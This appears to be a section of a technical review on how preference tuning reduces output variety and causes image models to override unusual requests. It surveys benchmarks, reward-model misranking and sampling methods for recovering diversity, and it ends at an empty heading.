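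The benchmark covers 30 kinds of object and 494 attributes. A language model turned captions of everyday photographs into 930 prompts without an attribute and 14,641 with one. Teotia and colleagues generated 30 pictures for each prompt that named an attribute, and the same total number for the prompts without one. Flow-Int in the table is an unreleased model.

| Model (billion parameters) | Guidance scale | Does-It | Can-It |
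|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (1.5) | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (1.9) | 2 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Flow-Int (1.9) | 5 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int (1.9) | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1) | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| Flux Dev (12) | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The three Flow-Int rows use the same weights, so guidance must have caused the differences between them. Most of the improvement in compliance came between guidance scales of 2 and 5. Raising the scale from 5 to 7.5 added only 0.006 to compliance and reduced default variety by about as much as the increase from 2 to 5 did.

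The four models differ in size, data and tuning, so comparing them can't show what tuning does. Size doesn't fully explain how well they follow unusual requests. Flux Dev, the largest, had trouble drawing boats on land, which the other three could do. All four had trouble drawing upside-down bowls.

Models rarely drew some attributes on request, even though they drew them by default. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so when asked. Flow-Int had the same problem with full refrigerators. A preference for typical pictures can't easily explain this, because closed wings are common in the model's default outputs. The cause may be the training captions. People seldom write that a bird's wings are closed, so a model has few examples of what the phrase means and may respond mainly to the word "wings".

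Much of the default also comes from the training data. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a single public dataset and scored the training pictures the same way as the generated ones. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, so a narrow default can largely reflect narrow data, even without preference tuning.

DIMCIM covers only fairly sensible requests because the language model skipped combinations that sounded unnatural. It also leaves out people, and none of its prompts describes a picture that raters would dislike.

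### Requests for unattractive pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such requests in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and chose two to four ways for each picture to look bad, such as blur, poor lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. They took the descriptions of these flaws from guidelines that human raters had used to mark pictures down. Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles text and images, then rewrote each caption to ask for the chosen flaws.

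Ten image models each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Qwen3-VL judged which of the two pictures better matched the rewritten caption. A model succeeded only if Qwen3-VL chose the picture made from that caption, and a tie counted as a failure.

The table also gives each unusual picture's average score from HPSv3, a reward model, when paired with the original caption. A higher score means the picture still looked conventionally attractive.

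| Model | What its tuning rewarded | Success | HPSv3 score of unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | (starting point for the next two) | 56% | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | General aesthetics and prompt match | 36% | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 60% | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 78% | 7.7 |
| SDXL | (comparison for Playground) | 72% | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 58% | 7.1 |
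| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | (starting point for the next two) | 71% | 6.5 |
| GenEval version | Following prompts about objects | 72% | 6.6 |
| PickScore version | People's general preferences | 69% | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Closed commercial model | 99% | 2.7 |

DanceFlux failed to improve on its own ordinary picture about 64% of the time. Its success rate was 20 points below that of Flux Dev, the model it came from, and Playground's was 14 points below SDXL's. Guo and colleagues compared each pair's successes and failures on the same prompts using McNemar's test. The p-value was below $10^{-10}$ for DanceFlux and below $10^{-5}$ for Playground, so neither drop is plausibly due to chance.

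These success rates are lenient. A model that ignored the rewriting would produce two equally unsuitable pictures, and the judge might still choose the right one up to half the time. A picture also succeeds if it is only slightly better than the other, so it can pass without most of the requested flaws. Flux Dev's 56% may therefore include few pictures that a user would accept.

To check the judge, 18 people rated a sample of 40 items. Their ratings agreed strongly with the judge's (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). When ties were counted as failures, as in the table, the judge matched them 85% of the time. The sample left out pictures that might upset people, so it is less informative about negative moods.

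DanceFlux might have failed because it couldn't produce an unattractive picture from scratch. To test this, Guo and colleagues gave it unattractive pictures made by Nano Banana and had it redraw them at half strength with the same unusual prompts. DanceFlux raised the HPSv3 score by 3.1 points on average and Flux Krea raised it by 2.2, so both models cleaned up the pictures even when they had a suitable one to start from. However, Flux Krea isn't derived from Flux Dev, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DanceFlux's tuning.

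#### Happy and angry faces

A simpler test used prompts for faces with particular emotions. BLIP, a small model trained to match pictures with text, scored how well each face showed the requested emotion.

| Model | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| PrefFlux | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
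| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Flux Dev did about equally well on all four emotions. DanceFlux was better at happy faces and worse at the other three, which widened the gap between happy and angry faces from −0.01 to 0.34. This is the study's clearest sign of an override, because a general loss of skill at drawing emotions would also have lowered the score for happy faces, the typical request.

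When the prompt mentioned the emotion only once, among neutral details, DanceFlux usually failed to show it and drew a neutral or even cheerful face instead. Guo and colleagues saw something similar with prompts for anti-war art. For one of these, DanceFlux made a clean picture with a warm, happy feeling, while Nano Banana and Flux Krea drew the horror that the prompt described. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture the highest of five models' pictures for that prompt, although this is only one example.

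### Reward models that prefer the wrong picture

If a reward model scores faithful pictures too low, preference tuning can train an image model to go against the user's request. Guo and colleagues tested reward models for this fault by giving them both pictures and the rewritten caption. They counted how often the reward models gave a higher score to the picture that Qwen3-VL had judged more faithful, leaving out ties.

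The table's last column gives the area under the curve, which measures how well the scores separate pairs in which the unusual picture is more faithful from pairs in which the ordinary picture is. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Scorer | Chose the faithful picture | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 97% | 0.888 |
| CLIP (not trained on preferences) | 91% | 0.810 |
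| GPT-5-Chat (a general model, as a check) | 85% | not given |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.713 |
| HPS | 84% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.709 |
| MPS | 71% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.385 |

HPSv3 favoured the faithful picture only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. BLIP did so well that the captions can't have been too complicated for a small model. Several of the reward models started from BLIP or CLIP and were then trained on people's choices, so that training probably made them worse at this task. HPSv3 started from neither, so its low score can't be compared with its starting model's score.

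PickScore was as accurate as GPT-5-Chat, which seems to count against the idea that reward models are generally biased, although the comparison makes PickScore look better than it is. The published F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, imply that the unusual, uglier picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten or more, so a scorer that always chose it would have done at least as well as PickScore. Guo and colleagues also counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the ordinary picture, which was rarely right. PickScore's area under the curve is well below those of CLIP and BLIP, so it is worse at recognising a faithful picture than its accuracy suggests. Still, it usually gave the faithful picture the higher score, which is what matters for the direction in which tuning pushes a model.

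The emotion test for reward models used pictures that differed as little as possible except in emotion. Nano Banana generated a happy picture, then edited it to show anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt specified the negative emotion, HPSv3 preferred the matching picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. HPSv3 seems to reward a cheerful expression even when the prompt specifies a different one.

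Real paintings also received low scores. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.7, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1. Some reward models scored about 10,000 real artworks below the output of early image generators. This is weaker evidence, because the reward models were built for generated pictures and may handle photographs of paintings badly for reasons other than how unusual the paintings are.

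### Why some tuned models still comply

If misranking causes overrides, compliance should fall less in models tuned on rewards that rank pictures correctly. The results fit this prediction. DanceFlux's reward combined CLIP with HPSv2.1, which favoured the faithful picture only 57% of the time, and its success rate fell by 20 points. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost only two points when tuned on PickScore, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.57).

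Tuning for prompt-following raised success by two points in the GenEval version and by four in PrefFlux. Both gains are small enough to be noise with 300 prompts. The pattern is only suggestive, because the test covered a handful of models with different starting points and training methods. None of them was tuned on HPSv3, the reward model with the worst ranking.

The PickScore version did change in a way that the success rate doesn't show. Its unusual pictures scored 10.7 on HPSv3, compared with 6.5 before tuning, and the gap in attractiveness between them and the ordinary pictures shrank from 5.2 points to 2.8. The unusual picture still beat the ordinary one about as often as before, but it had probably become a milder version of what the prompt asked for. Ratings from a separate judge, which scored each visual quality without seeing the prompt, showed the same shift.

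Flux Krea was also preference-tuned, yet it complied with unusual requests far more often than Flux Dev. Its developers tuned it towards their own taste rather than an average one, and started from an earlier, rawer checkpoint. Guo and colleagues didn't test that checkpoint, so the higher compliance could come from the starting point, the choice of taste or lighter tuning.

Nano Banana is the most important exception. HPSv3 rated its ordinary pictures about as attractive as Flux Dev's (12.1 against 12.2), but it followed the unusual captions 99% of the time. A model can therefore produce attractive pictures by default and still follow unusual requests. The model is closed, so it is unclear how Google achieved this.

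### What a prompt-following reward improves

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, examined how reward tuning affects each skill separately. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO was also one of the methods that reduced the variety of pictures when Chen and colleagues used it with an aesthetic reward.

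They generated 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts not used in training. The table shows how often a single picture was correct, and the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 pictures was correct.

| Skill | One picture: before | One picture: after | One of 32: before | One of 32: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
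| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | 100% |
| Two objects with different colours | 37% | 79% | 90% | 98% |

No skill got worse after tuning. For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the original model could already draw almost everything within 32 attempts, and tuning mainly made correct pictures more frequent. For positions, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", tuning also added new abilities. The original model failed all 32 attempts at 31 of the position prompts, and the tuned model succeeded on those prompts 93% of the time.

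Zhang and Liu suggest that success on some position prompts carried over to the others because the same weights handle all of them. Dierking and colleagues saw a similar spillover in language models, but it was harmful.

A separate version tuned on a reward for readable text also improved. The share of pictures with exactly the requested words rose from 19% to 64%.

#### Brown oranges and white sandwiches

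Some GenEval prompts are unusual. The original model drew "a purple carrot" correctly in 7 of 128 attempts, and the tuned model did so in 20 of 32. For "an elephant below a horse", the original model succeeded in 0 of 128 attempts and the tuned model in 19 of 32.

Given the prompt "a brown orange", the model coloured the fruit orange every time, both before and after tuning, so this tuning didn't cause it to ignore the requested colour. A third version, tuned without the KL penalty, succeeded in 31 of 32 attempts by drawing a dried slice. The penalty had kept the tuned model close to the original, including its mistake on this prompt.

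Removing the penalty made other results worse. Every picture took on the same pale background, and success rates fell more than 10 percentage points below the original model's on ten prompts, compared with one prompt with the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, the version with the penalty in 27 and the version without it in 1. A KL penalty can therefore preserve the starting model's failures as well as its ability to produce unusual outputs.

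The detector also caused some apparent failures. The original model drew "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong, although many users would accept the picture. The reward came from the same detector, so some of the measured gains may reflect closer agreement with the detector rather than better pictures.

#### Less variety and better compliance

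Variety fell as compliance rose. The average distance between pictures from the same prompt dropped from 0.36 to 0.24. Among only the correct pictures, it dropped from 0.34 to 0.24, so having fewer failed pictures explains little of the loss. On the position prompts, the tuned model tended to repeat one layout, with the two objects apart on a plain background.

The same tuning narrowed the model's outputs and made it better at following requests, including some unusual ones. This is strong evidence that a loss of variety doesn't by itself cause overrides. However, the improvement may not extend to every kind of request. Tuning this model with Flow-GRPO on GenEval raised its success on GenEval from 51% to 91%, but in the test by Guo and colleagues, the tuned version was hardly any better than the original at making unattractive pictures.

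### Requests against a stereotype

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenes to test what image models draw by default and whether they follow explicit requests. Each of its 1,831 scenes has a neutral prompt, one that adds a stereotypical attribute and one that adds the opposite attribute. For example, the neutral prompt "a mover helping with relocation" has versions that specify a man and a woman. The stereotypes come from two collections of sentences written by people.

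The image model Qwen-Image generated three pictures per prompt, and only scenes whose neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype were kept. A judge model then classified each picture as showing the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. Neutral prompts produced the stereotype 52% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.

| Neutral pictures that show the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeed | Requests for the opposite that succeed | Requests for the opposite that produce the stereotype |
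|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% | 3% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% | not given |
| All three | 97% | 54% | 31% |

When the default was strongest, nearly a third of the requests for the opposite attribute produced the stereotype instead. Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture even when the prompt asked for a woman mover.

Dai and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the two kinds of request grows with the strength of the default. But between the last two rows, it grows because requests for the stereotype succeed more often, which is almost inevitable if the model draws the stereotype anyway. Requests for the opposite succeed about equally often in both rows. For these requests, a stronger default mainly seems to change the failed pictures, which show the stereotype more often and neither attribute less often.

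Some attributes, such as nationality, are hard to recognise in any picture, which would lower success for both kinds of request. This makes the first row an unreliable baseline for weak defaults, so these results don't establish whether a strong default makes compliance harder.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the gap rose from 0 to 59 points as the model's own default grew stronger. The share of images showing the stereotype when the prompt requested the opposite also rose, from 4% to 48%. Neither model was compared with a version from before tuning, so both the stereotypes and the overrides could come from the training pictures rather than from tuning.

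#### A high match score on neutral prompts

Dai and colleagues also report how often pictures match neutral prompts, with scores of 99.6% for GPT Image 2, 98.2% for Nano Banana 2, 87.5% for Qwen-Image and 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3. A picture of a male mover matches the prompt "a mover", so GPT Image 2's score doesn't show that it would draw a woman on request. The study measured whether models followed requests that went against the stereotype for only Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.

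*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) similarly distinguishes details that a model adds without being asked from requested details that it gets wrong. It argues that match scores measure only errors in the requested details.

Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21% of the neutral prompts, mostly ones about race, religion or profession. Counting only the returned pictures would hide these refusals.

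### Rare and impossible subjects in current models

Some requests are unusual because they combine things that almost never appear together in the training data. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a model that can draw both dolphins and thorns may still draw an ordinary dolphin when asked for a thorny one. The paper calls this "prior dominance" because the object's common form suppresses the rare attribute. It attributes the problem to sparse data, which would affect a model before any preference tuning.

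Rewriting the prompt in more detail doesn't always help. In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, a diffusion model failed to draw "a sunflower with legs running" even after a language model had added detail to the prompt.

Researchers had similar trouble making counterfactual pictures to test other models for *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). They prompted Google's Gemini for pictures such as an animal with the wrong number of legs, and had to reject many of the results. The rejections are consistent with a preference for familiar forms, but some pictures were rejected for being ambiguous or of poor quality.

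The strongest models still fail most of the hardest prompts. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests the limits of image models with tasks that include counterfactual instructions, symbols, physical consistency and hidden calculations. Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. It did best among the closed models on counterfactual instructions.

GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 under strict marking, and 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. The image model probably failed on many of the original prompts because it didn't infer what they implied. Neither a lack of drawing ability nor a fixed preference for typical pictures explains these failures, since it could draw the pictures once the prompts were rewritten. Rewriting by a smaller model, PromptEnhancer-32B, barely improved the score. These scores cover all the tasks, so the benefit for counterfactual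 prompts alone could be larger or smaller.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) has a design that can distinguish reasoning failures from drawing failures. Each item has three prompts: a scene under normal laws, the same scene under an altered law with the visible result described, and the altered scene without that description. If gravity were reversed, for instance, one prompt would say that the apples rest on the ceiling and another would leave the model to infer it. A model that draws the apples on the ceiling only when the prompt says they are there has a reasoning problem. If it leaves them on the floor despite that description, it has either overridden the request or cannot draw the scene.

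## Recovering variety at generation time

Without retraining a model, users can change its sampling settings, the wording of a request and, with many image models, the random noise a picture starts from. Most of these changes make default outputs more varied. Few studies have tested whether they also help users get a specific unusual output they ask for.

### Raising the temperature

The obvious way to get more varied output from a language model is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. In principle, this can undo preference tuning's amplification of raters' preferences. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ turns even odds into about 58 to 1 in favour of A. A temperature of 10 would bring the odds back to 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' split.

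But raising the temperature also makes wrong tokens more likely. Suppose A and B are single tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000 others that make no sense at this point, each with a probability of one in a billion.

| Temperature | A | B | All wrong tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 23% | 3.0% | 74% |

B's share peaks at about 6% and then falls, because the wrong tokens gain faster than B does. At a temperature of 10, the model would almost never choose A or B.

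In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 language models and found that their next-token distributions had a similar shape, with a sharp peak and a long tail of valid and invalid tokens. They prove that the loss of variety grows with output length. Suppose an output has $m$ points where more than one token would be valid, and probabilities fall geometrically with rank. If nearly all outputs must be valid, the effective number of different outputs is at most about $2^{-m}$ times the number of valid ones, or about 0.1% for ten such points.

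Samplers such as top-p cut off the least likely tokens, which works well only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. In story writing, they often don't. Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed stories from tokens at many ranks, had a judge model rate the results, and often found valid tokens far down the ranking. They then restricted the first two tokens to those the judge had accepted and let the model continue normally. This gave an embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for temperature alone. The scores varied a lot between prompts, but they suggest that the distribution still contains good alternatives that ordinary samplers can't pick out.

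Temperature also has less effect after tuning. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) measured the variety of models' play in games. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the base model's variety score by about 0.73, but the fine-tuned model's by only 0.09. Raising it further to 1.3 added 0.48 for the base model and 0.06 for the fine-tuned model.

Even when a higher temperature adds randomness, the output may not vary the way human text does. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that output at a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data but not its distribution. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) reports that higher temperatures often reduce recall.

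*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a toy model that a higher temperature can lower the entropy of whole texts, because samplers apply temperature to one token at a time. Suppose a model begins 90% of its texts with a word that has 100 equally likely continuations, and the other 10% with a word that has only one. At a temperature of 2, the first word's share drops to 75%, and the effective number of different texts falls from about 87 to 55.

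One way to recover variety is to randomise the plan more than the wording. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model first samples an intent at a high temperature and then writes the response. For comments on news stories, this made their meanings more varied at a given temperature and kept the text coherent at higher temperatures.

Raising the temperature moves the chance that a model complies with an unusual request towards 50%. If one early token decides whether a story ends unhappily, as requested, a temperature of 2 raises compliance from 17% to 31%, but lowers it to 81% for a model that already complies 95% of the time. A higher temperature also produces more nonsense tokens, which these figures leave out, so it is a poor way to stop models overriding unusual requests.

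### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Changing the request works better. In Verbalized Sampling, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose alongside their account of typicality bias, the user asks for a small set of answers instead of one:

1. Ask for five responses, each with a probability, drawn at random from the full distribution.
2. To get rarer responses, require each probability to be below a threshold, such as 0.10.
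3. Keep all five, or pick one at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. Repeat the request if five are not enough. Asking for too many at once lowers their quality.

Their explanation is that a tuned model gives its most typical response to any prompt, but the typical response depends on the prompt. A request for one joke gets the model's stock joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities gets a varied set, which may resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining. To check this, they had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset (a KL divergence of 0.12). However, the model writes these probabilities as text, so a joke labelled 0.08 need not have an 8% chance of appearing when someone asks for a joke.

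Another, simpler explanation is that when a model writes five jokes in one response, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues tested a request for five answers without probabilities, which helps separate the two explanations. The table averages their results over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes. Diversity is the mean pairwise distance as a percentage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated quality out of 100.

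| Task | Diversity: one answer at a time | Diversity: plain list | Diversity: Verbalized Sampling | Quality: one at a time | Quality: plain list | Quality: Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, accounts for about 60% of the gain on stories, two thirds on poems and 85% on jokes. Human ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), showed a similar pattern for jokes, rising from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and to 3.01 with probabilities. The probabilities mattered more for poems, where ratings rose from 1.90 to 2.07 with a plain list and to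 2.39 with probabilities.

The average loss of quality is small, but models differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B lost six to eight points on all three tasks, and GPT-4.1 lost about five on poems and stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nine points on poems, although it was judging its own work. Having the model reason first, or spreading the request over several turns, often recovered some of the lost quality.

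Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more. For poems with the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain much more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.8 points against 6.2), but GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini (4.6 against 6.4).

They tested other uses too:

- In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the amounts that models donated were closer to what people gave.
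- On 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", models covered more of the answers, and almost all of their responses were still correct.
- They had models write 1,000 maths questions and trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 30.6% with questions written one at a time, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. Without this training it was 32.8%, so the less varied questions made the small models worse.

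The last result is good evidence that the added variety is useful, because it doesn't depend on an embedding or a judge.

An independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), was less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. It asked models for as many answers as possible to simple questions and measured how many of the correct answers they gave. Llama 8B's first 100 answers included 92% of the correct ones with a plain request for all answers and 89% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For GPT-4o, the figures were 93% and 78%.

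Much of that gap seems to come from where the instruction appears. The original method puts it in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. When the plain request also went there, it reached only 83% and 76%, slightly less than Verbalized Sampling. These were factual questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about stories, but it does support the view that asking for many answers matters more than asking for their probabilities.

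None of these tests included a request for one specified unusual output. The threshold in step 2 is a request for something unusual, and diversity rose as Zhang and colleagues lowered it, but the model still chooses which unusual output to write. Generating five responses could help with an override by giving the model more chances to comply. If each response had an independent 20% chance of complying, at least one of the five would comply 67% of the time. But responses in one list are not independent, and the model might misread the request the same way in all of them.

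### Whether tuning destroys the variety

The Olmo 3 study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, concludes that lost diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". It measured something different from Verbalized Sampling, which appears to contradict it. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 separate answers to an unchanged prompt and intervened at generation time by removing the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the prompt to ask for several answers at once, so the model could see its earlier answers as it wrote each new one. A model can give nearly the same answer to 16 separate requests and still write five different ones when the prompt asks for five.

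Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of Tulu-3 70B's poems at each stage of tuning. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. When each request asked for one poem, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% at every stage, so a different prompt can still recover much of the variety that DPO seems to remove. That is about a third below the base model's level, although some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems.

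The Olmo 3 conclusion therefore holds for the change that Karouzos and colleagues tested, but not for everything a user can do. They are right that the default stays narrow, so someone who types "write a poem" will still get the usual poem.

The same approach can vary the prompts for an image model. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* shows five nearly identical photorealistic astronauts on horses, made from standard prompts. With Verbalized Sampling, the five pictures are in different styles, including watercolour and baroque painting. This can work even if the image model's default output is very narrow, as long as the model follows the varied prompts.

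### Guiding only the middle steps

With image models, a user can also reduce the guidance that narrows the pictures. Turning it down throughout tends to make pictures match their prompts less well. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed interval guidance, which applies it only to a middle part of the run. The sampling rule stays the same, but the guidance scale now depends on the noise level $t$:

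$$\gamma(t) = \begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } t_{\text{low}} \le t \le t_{\text{high}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The theory of Jin and colleagues explains why guidance works best in the middle of the run, since strong guidance loses rare kinds of picture early on and fine variation late. They also found that varying the strength over the run improved both quality and diversity. Limiting guidance to an interval also saves computation, because the sampler needs only the prompted prediction outside it.

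Interval guidance only slightly reduces how well images match ordinary prompts, but it could reduce the match more for atypical requests. If a model rarely draws an angry face without guidance, removing guidance from the early steps, which settle the overall composition, may lead it to draw the usual face instead. Testing this would require prompts that name rare attributes, but the published comparisons use general prompts.

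### Choosing the starting noise

Every picture starts from random noise, and some starting points lead to the most typical picture more readily than others. DivIn, short for Diversity-inducing Initialization, is a method by Li and colleagues that adjusts the noise before sampling begins. It first estimates the finished picture from the starting noise $x$ in a single step, once with the prompt and once without. The distance between the two estimates measures how strongly the prompt pulls on that starting point:

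$$U(x,c) = \lVert \hat x_0(x,c) - \hat x_0(x,\varnothing)\rVert$$

DivIn then moves the noise to where the pull is weaker:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\big(\tau\,\nabla U(x,c) + x\big) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

The term with $\tau$ reduces the pull. The standalone $x$ term draws the noise back towards the centre of its normal distribution, and $\xi$ is fresh random noise that keeps different starting points from gathering in one place. The step size is $\eta$. One update is usually enough and adds about 3% to the time per picture.

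Li and colleagues compared DivIn with interval guidance. In the table, recall and FID come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNet classes, while the Vendi Score (at most 4), CLIP score and ImageReward come from Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 500 general prompts.

| Method | Recall | FID (lower is better) | Vendi Score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.503 | 16.7 | 1.80 | 34.04 | 0.544 |
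| Interval guidance | 0.564 | 15.5 | 1.96 | 33.92 | 0.521 |
| DivIn | 0.569 | 16.2 | 1.86 | 34.01 | 0.534 |
| Both | 0.576 | 15.9 | 1.97 | 33.95 | 0.501 |

On the older model, the two methods raised recall by about the same amount. On the newer one, interval guidance added more variety than the other method but reduced prompt match slightly more. Combining them barely improved on interval guidance alone, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

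Setting $\tau$ to zero left recall at 0.500, so simply reshuffling the noise doesn't help. Raising $\tau$ from its usual 0.6 to 1 increased recall to 0.607 but lowered precision from 0.825 to 0.807.

DivIn looks for starting points where the prompt has less influence. This suits a prompt like "a portrait" but could work against a rare request that the model already follows weakly. The CLIP score dropped very little, but it was averaged over general prompts, so it wouldn't reveal a problem with a few unusual ones.

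### Spreading out a whole batch

DivIn adjusts each starting point separately, so it can't know whether two pictures in a batch will look alike. DetNO, the method that Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, introduce, adjusts all the starting points together. It estimates the finished picture $\hat z_i$ from each one, shrinks it to a coarse version $\bar z_i$, and builds a table of similarities:

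$$S_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \bar z_i - \bar z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It then repeatedly moves the noise $z_i$ down the gradient of a loss:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i - \eta\,\nabla_{z_i}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\det(S + \varepsilon I) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \hat z_i - \hat z_i^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The determinant measures the volume that the batch spans. Three arrows lying flat on a table span no volume, however wide the angles between them, so a method that only pushes pairs apart can miss this kind of redundancy. The second term keeps each estimate close to $\hat z_i^{\text{ref}}$, the estimate from the original noise, so that the pictures stay plausible. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the calculation stable.

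The determinant also pushes near-duplicates apart most strongly. For two pictures with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$ (ignoring $\varepsilon$), and the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is $2s/(1-s^2)$. The slope is 1.3 at a similarity of 0.5 and 19.5 at 0.95. A loss that summed the similarities would have a slope of 1 in both cases.

Lee and colleagues first tried this on an artificial distribution with eight common modes holding 80% of the probability and eight rare ones holding the rest. Ordinary guidance recovered only the common modes. An earlier method based on pairs recovered the rare modes but only four of the common ones, while DetNO recovered all sixteen. They report that, on three versions of Stable Diffusion, DetNO did best on two measures of variety within a batch, including the Vendi Score. Classifiers trained on a few real pictures plus DetNO's generated ones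 also became more accurate, so some of the added variety was useful.

The second term could be a drawback for atypical requests. If the original noise would have produced a smiling face despite a prompt for an angry one, that term keeps the new picture close to the smiling one.

### Aiming at unusual examples of a class

Another approach deliberately looks for rare pictures. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, use the older kind of guidance, with a separate classifier, but reverse its direction. To draw rare examples of class $y$, the sampler aims for

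$$\tilde p(x_t \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid y)\; p(y \mid x_t)^{-a}\; p(y \mid \hat x_0)^{b}$$

The factor with $-a$ favours pictures that are hard for the classifier to recognise as members of the class. On its own, this would soon produce broken pictures, so the factor with $b$ pulls the model's current estimate of the finished picture, $\hat x_0$, back towards the class. Raising $a$ increases recall and lowers fidelity, and raising $b$ does the opposite. Singh and colleagues report better recall at a similar FID for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. At 256 by 256, they give only visual examples from a few classes.

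The method works with a fixed list of ImageNet classes, so users can't type requests into it. Even a text version would give them an unusual example of the class without letting them choose which one. It could also work against a specific request, because it does the reverse of ordinary guidance. If the class were "angry man", it would favour men whose anger is hard to see.

### Ten story ideas or one rare picture

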